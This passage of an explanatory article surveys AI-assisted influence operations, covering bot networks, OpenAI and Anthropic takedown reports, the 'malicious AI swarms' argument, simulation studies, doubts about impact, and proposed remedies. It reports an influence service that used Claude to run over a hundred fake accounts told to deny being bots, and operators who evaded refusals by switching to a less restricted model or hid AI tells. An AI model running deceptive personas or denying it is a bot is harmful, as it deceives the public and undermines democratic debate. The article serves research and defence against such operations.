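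Later disclosures confirm that other operators also used language models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, though these included hackers and scammers as well as influence operations. OpenAI can see what its users ask for, so it can catch an operator who filters out every refusal before posting. But it cannot see what people do with open models on their own computers, so its count is a minimum too.

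### Three forecasts and their record

In 2023, Yang and Menczer expected that operators would stop posting tweets that revealed a language model had written them, that bots would become autonomous agents, and that generated images would appear alongside generated text.

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who described the network of political reply bots in *Digital Yard Signs*, found that it was still posting self-revealing tweets like fox8's in May 2024, when one account told Senator Sherrod Brown that it was "an AI language model trained by OpenAI". In June the operator switched to Dolphin, a model tuned to refuse less, much as Yang and Menczer had predicted. Dolphin then exposed the network in a different way, by adding notes about its instructions. According to one note, the tweet assumed the user wanted "a response from a right-wing perspective". Other posts contained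 scraps of a published prompt that promises the model a $2,000 tip for obedience and threatens to kill a kitten if it refuses. These leaks revealed more about the operator's aims than fox8's refusals had.

Other operators have been more careful. OpenAI described a scam network, probably based in Cambodia, that asked ChatGPT to remove the long dashes from its text. People online had been discussing these dashes as a sign of AI writing for months, so some operators evidently follow what the public knows about such signs.

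People can also fake self-revealing text. In June 2024 an X account posted what looked like a ChatGPT error message, which included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration and a notice that the user's credits had run out. OpenAI's investigators concluded in *Hoax* (2024) that someone had apparently written the message by hand, since its code was invalid and got the model's name wrong. The person behind the account, who was probably in the United States, had used OpenAI's models for earlier posts, mostly to pick arguments on subjects such as motorcycles and whether the earth is flat. The fake message got only five reposts, but tweets about it spread at least a thousand times further.

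One screenshot of a refusal is therefore poor evidence that an account is a bot, let alone a Russian one. The hoax only slightly weakens the evidence that fox8 was a botnet, because a forger would have needed more than a thousand accounts, most of them years old, and three websites to fake the network.

The forecast about autonomy has come partly true. Fox8's operator seems to have used ChatGPT only to write, while ordinary software with preset rules ran the accounts. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that it had banned the operator of an "influence-as-a-service" business that used Claude to run over a hundred social media accounts for paying clients. Claude decided when the accounts would comment, like or share, according to the news site Candid.Technology, and the operator had instructed the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm when someone called them bots.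 Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reported that the operation had reached tens of thousands of real accounts.

This was a real step beyond fox8, but people still chose the clients and the messages. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model needed "substantial human direction for most operational steps" and could not manage a network of fake personas effectively by itself. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start. Newer models may need less direction.

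Many operators use language models for routine work such as writing reports. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operatives in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026) mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who also wanted status reports edited. ChatGPT refused to help that user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister.

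Fox8's operator stole selfies, while later operators have generated pictures and video. A Russian operation known as Stop News posted videos on TikTok and YouTube in which an AI-generated newsreader praised Russia's role in Africa, though it was generating far fewer still images in 2025 than the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels and to write posts promoting the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank whose index of national sovereignty flattered Russia. The articles on the institute's website did not come from ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of them and found that the operators had copied 34 from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name.

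The measured reach of these operations varies widely, and so do the measures.

| Operation | Task | Size | Measured reach | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US political network, 2024 | Support mostly Republican candidates in replies on X | At least 686 accounts, over 130,000 posts | Several dozen views for a typical post | *Digital Yard Signs* |
| Influence service, 2025 | Promote clients' political messages | Over 100 accounts | Tens of thousands of real accounts | Anthropic; Security Boulevard |
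| Stop News, 2025 | Praise Russia in Africa and criticise Ukraine | 56 TikTok and 50 YouTube videos | About 5,100 views per YouTube video; 105 likes per TikTok video | OpenAI |
| Burke Institute, August 2026 | Promote a supposed think tank and pro-Russian views | Accounts on five platforms, a dozen Telegram channels | Few views for typical posts; generally 10,000 to 20,000 followers per channel | OpenAI |
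| Russian operation in Latin America, October 2026 | Damage support for Ukraine | A fake research centre with local staff, and other fakes | Press coverage and a response from a European politician | NPR |
| Iranian operation, October 2026 | Place articles, mainly on the US–Iran war | Seven fake authors, almost 100 articles | At least 21 articles in one established outlet | NPR |

### The case for alarm

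Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) make the most developed argument that influence operations using language models could become far more dangerous, in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*. *Science* published it in January 2026, and Menczer is one of its 22 authors. They define a malicious AI swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt in real time to people's responses. The agents also need little human oversight and can work on several platforms.

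The argument starts from the fact that people give weight to what others seem to believe. This is reasonable when the judgements are independent, since many independent judgements together are often better than one expert's. But if one operator controls a hundred accounts that seem unconnected, a reader may count them as a hundred pieces of evidence when there is only one. Older botnets tried this with copied messages, which were easy to recognise. A swarm could give each account its own history and writing style, and place the accounts in communities that otherwise disagree, to make it look as if there were a broad consensus. It could also test thousands of variations of a message and spread whichever worked best.

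Schroeder and colleagues say that these harms depend on how platforms recommend and reward content. The known cases fall short of the definition. Fox8's accounts worked together on one platform, but nothing suggests that they remembered earlier conversations or learned from responses. Anthropic's influence service came closer, since it tracked each persona's history. Menczer wrote in Stuff that the threat was "no longer theoretical" and that the evidence suggested "these tactics are already being deployed". That is true of coordinated fake personas, but there was still "no clear evidence" in October 2026 of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risk for African countries.

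Menczer's other main support is a computer simulation from the Observatory on Social Media, described in *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* (Lou, Flammini and Menczer, 2019). The simulation used artificial networks of up to 10,000 accounts, including both people and bots. At each step, an account either posted something new or reposted an item from its feed, and it was more likely to repost more appealing items. The quality of a human post equaled its appeal, while bot posts had zero quality but could be very appealing.

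The researchers then varied the bots' tactics and measured the average quality of the posts that circulated among the simulated people. Infiltration, meaning how many people followed the bots, lowered quality the most. Quality fell sharply once the average person followed about 1% of the bots, and above that level the appeal of the bots' posts hardly mattered. Targeting people with many followers made little difference at low infiltration and reduced the harm at high infiltration, because the bad posts went mostly to a few feeds that were already full of them.

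*Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, by Truong, Lou and colleagues, is a later version of the study. It used the follower network of real accounts, the researchers explain in *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views* (Kiowa County Press). According to Menczer, infiltration was again by far the most effective tactic.

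Such a model can show which tactic does more harm if people and platforms behave as assumed, but it can't show that they do. Bot posts are worthless by definition, so some loss of quality is built in, and the informative results are the sharp threshold and the ranking of the tactics. Lou and colleagues call the model "extremely simplified". They showed that it could reproduce some patterns in real data, such as false stories spreading as widely as true ones, but other causes could produce those patterns too. The model measures what is in people's feeds and doesn't measure whether they believe it.

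The threshold gives a sense of scale. If the average person follows 1% of the bots, the average bot has 1% of the people as followers. A fox8 account had about 60 followers from outside the botnet. Even if all of them were real people, they would make up 1% of a community of only 6,000. The botnet was probably far below the threshold for crypto Twitter as a whole, but a similar effort could matter in a small local or professional group.

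### The case for doubt

Some doubt that writing was ever the main obstacle for influence operations. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps operators produce more text and translate it better, but doesn't help them put it in front of people "in a way that seems credible". If reaching people is the main obstacle, making text easier to produce changes little. OpenAI has an interest in finding that misuse of its products does limited harm, but outside researchers have reached similar conclusions.

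The Clemson network drew roughly one like or repost for every 23 posts. Linvill said in Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024) that AI-powered posts alone were unlikely to sway many voters that year. In 2026 X announced that it had found a Chinese bot farm of around 200,000 accounts, 200 of which had posted about AI and American data centres, according to Radio Big Boy's *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026). Linvill looked for those accounts and found at least 59 with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*.

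Demand may also limit influence operations. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large operation on Twitter around the 2016 US election, with people writing the posts. Schroeder and colleagues report that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Most of that small audience may have been people who already wanted such material and had little left to be persuaded of. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that AI removes the limits on speed and cost that held back its human staff.

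Low engagement is good evidence that most of the operations caught so far achieved little, but weaker evidence about what the technique can do. Linvill thought that X had probably suspended the data-centre accounts before they could gain a following, so their failure may reflect quick enforcement. Like counts also exclude people who read a reply without reacting to it. The Insider reported on another US network, most of whose accounts dated from September and October 2024. Its 123,000 replies drew 4.7 million views, only about 38 each, but nearly half of the posts received likes or comments.

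The Clemson network never tried the tactic that worked best in the simulation. Its accounts did not reply to people who answered them, so they had little chance of winning real followers. The influence service that Anthropic reported is a better test. It reached many real accounts, but nobody has shown that it changed their owners' minds.

The October 2026 cases suggest that both sides are partly right. OpenAI's investigators found that stories placed in established outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did, which supports Nimmo's point about distribution. The widest-reaching operation OpenAI had yet seen depended on impersonation, an old trick. Russian operatives said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news report about one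 event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. The operatives also used AI to generate fake material, but this was a minority of their work. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operation's research centre relied on local employees who apparently did not know whom they worked for.

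In the Iranian operation, however, better text helped the operators reach an audience. They used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles under invented names, and editors at real outlets published them. Linvill told NPR that an Iranian operation "would have struggled a lot more" with this a few years earlier. Easily produced replies from unknown accounts have mostly failed to find an audience, but fluent writing seems to help a good deal when operators can use it to reach an outlet's existing readers.

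### Remedies

Better access to platform data would do the most to settle the dispute, because researchers could then search large samples of accounts for bots instead of waiting for an operator to make a mistake. The fox8 study depended on data access that Twitter stopped giving researchers for free in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that the study might become impossible to repeat. In 2026 Menczer wrote in Stuff that researchers no longer had the data they needed to monitor such manipulation, and that the US government had cut funding for research on it. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to share data with vetted researchers who study systemic risks, but the researchers must apply for each project. Privacy is the main difficulty with sharing this data, because the records that expose a botnet also reveal whom real people follow and talk to.

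Yang and Menczer also suggest that platforms could be required to make account holders prove that their content is organic before showing it to a large audience. Verifying that a person holds the account would not show that the person wrote the post. Schroeder and colleagues also point out that many people have no identity documents, that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that dissidents may need anonymity. The rule would also miss operations like the Clemson network, whose replies each reached only a few dozen people.

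Watermarks are hidden signals in generated text, such as slightly altered word frequencies, that let a detector recognise it. Menczer wants AI companies and platforms to adopt them more aggressively. But paraphrasing weakens them, and someone who runs an open model can remove them. The Clemson network's switch to Dolphin shows that an operator will readily leave a company's model for a less restricted one.

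Limits on paying for fake engagement would make bots less profitable. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms stop sharing revenue from content posted by bot swarms and publish audited figures for bot traffic. Platforms have a reason to resist, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that attract advertisers. Such limits would do little against governments, which don't need the money, or against botnets like fox8, whose operators seem to have sought profit on outside websites.

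Public warnings are the easiest remedy, but they can backfire. Yang and Menczer cite research which found that telling people about social bots in advance may amplify their existing biases. For example, someone who expects bots may see them mainly among political opponents. The fake error message of 2024 spread partly because it fit what people already believed about Russian trolls. Linvill told Axios that year that anyone talking about politics online was "probably" talking to "a real person".
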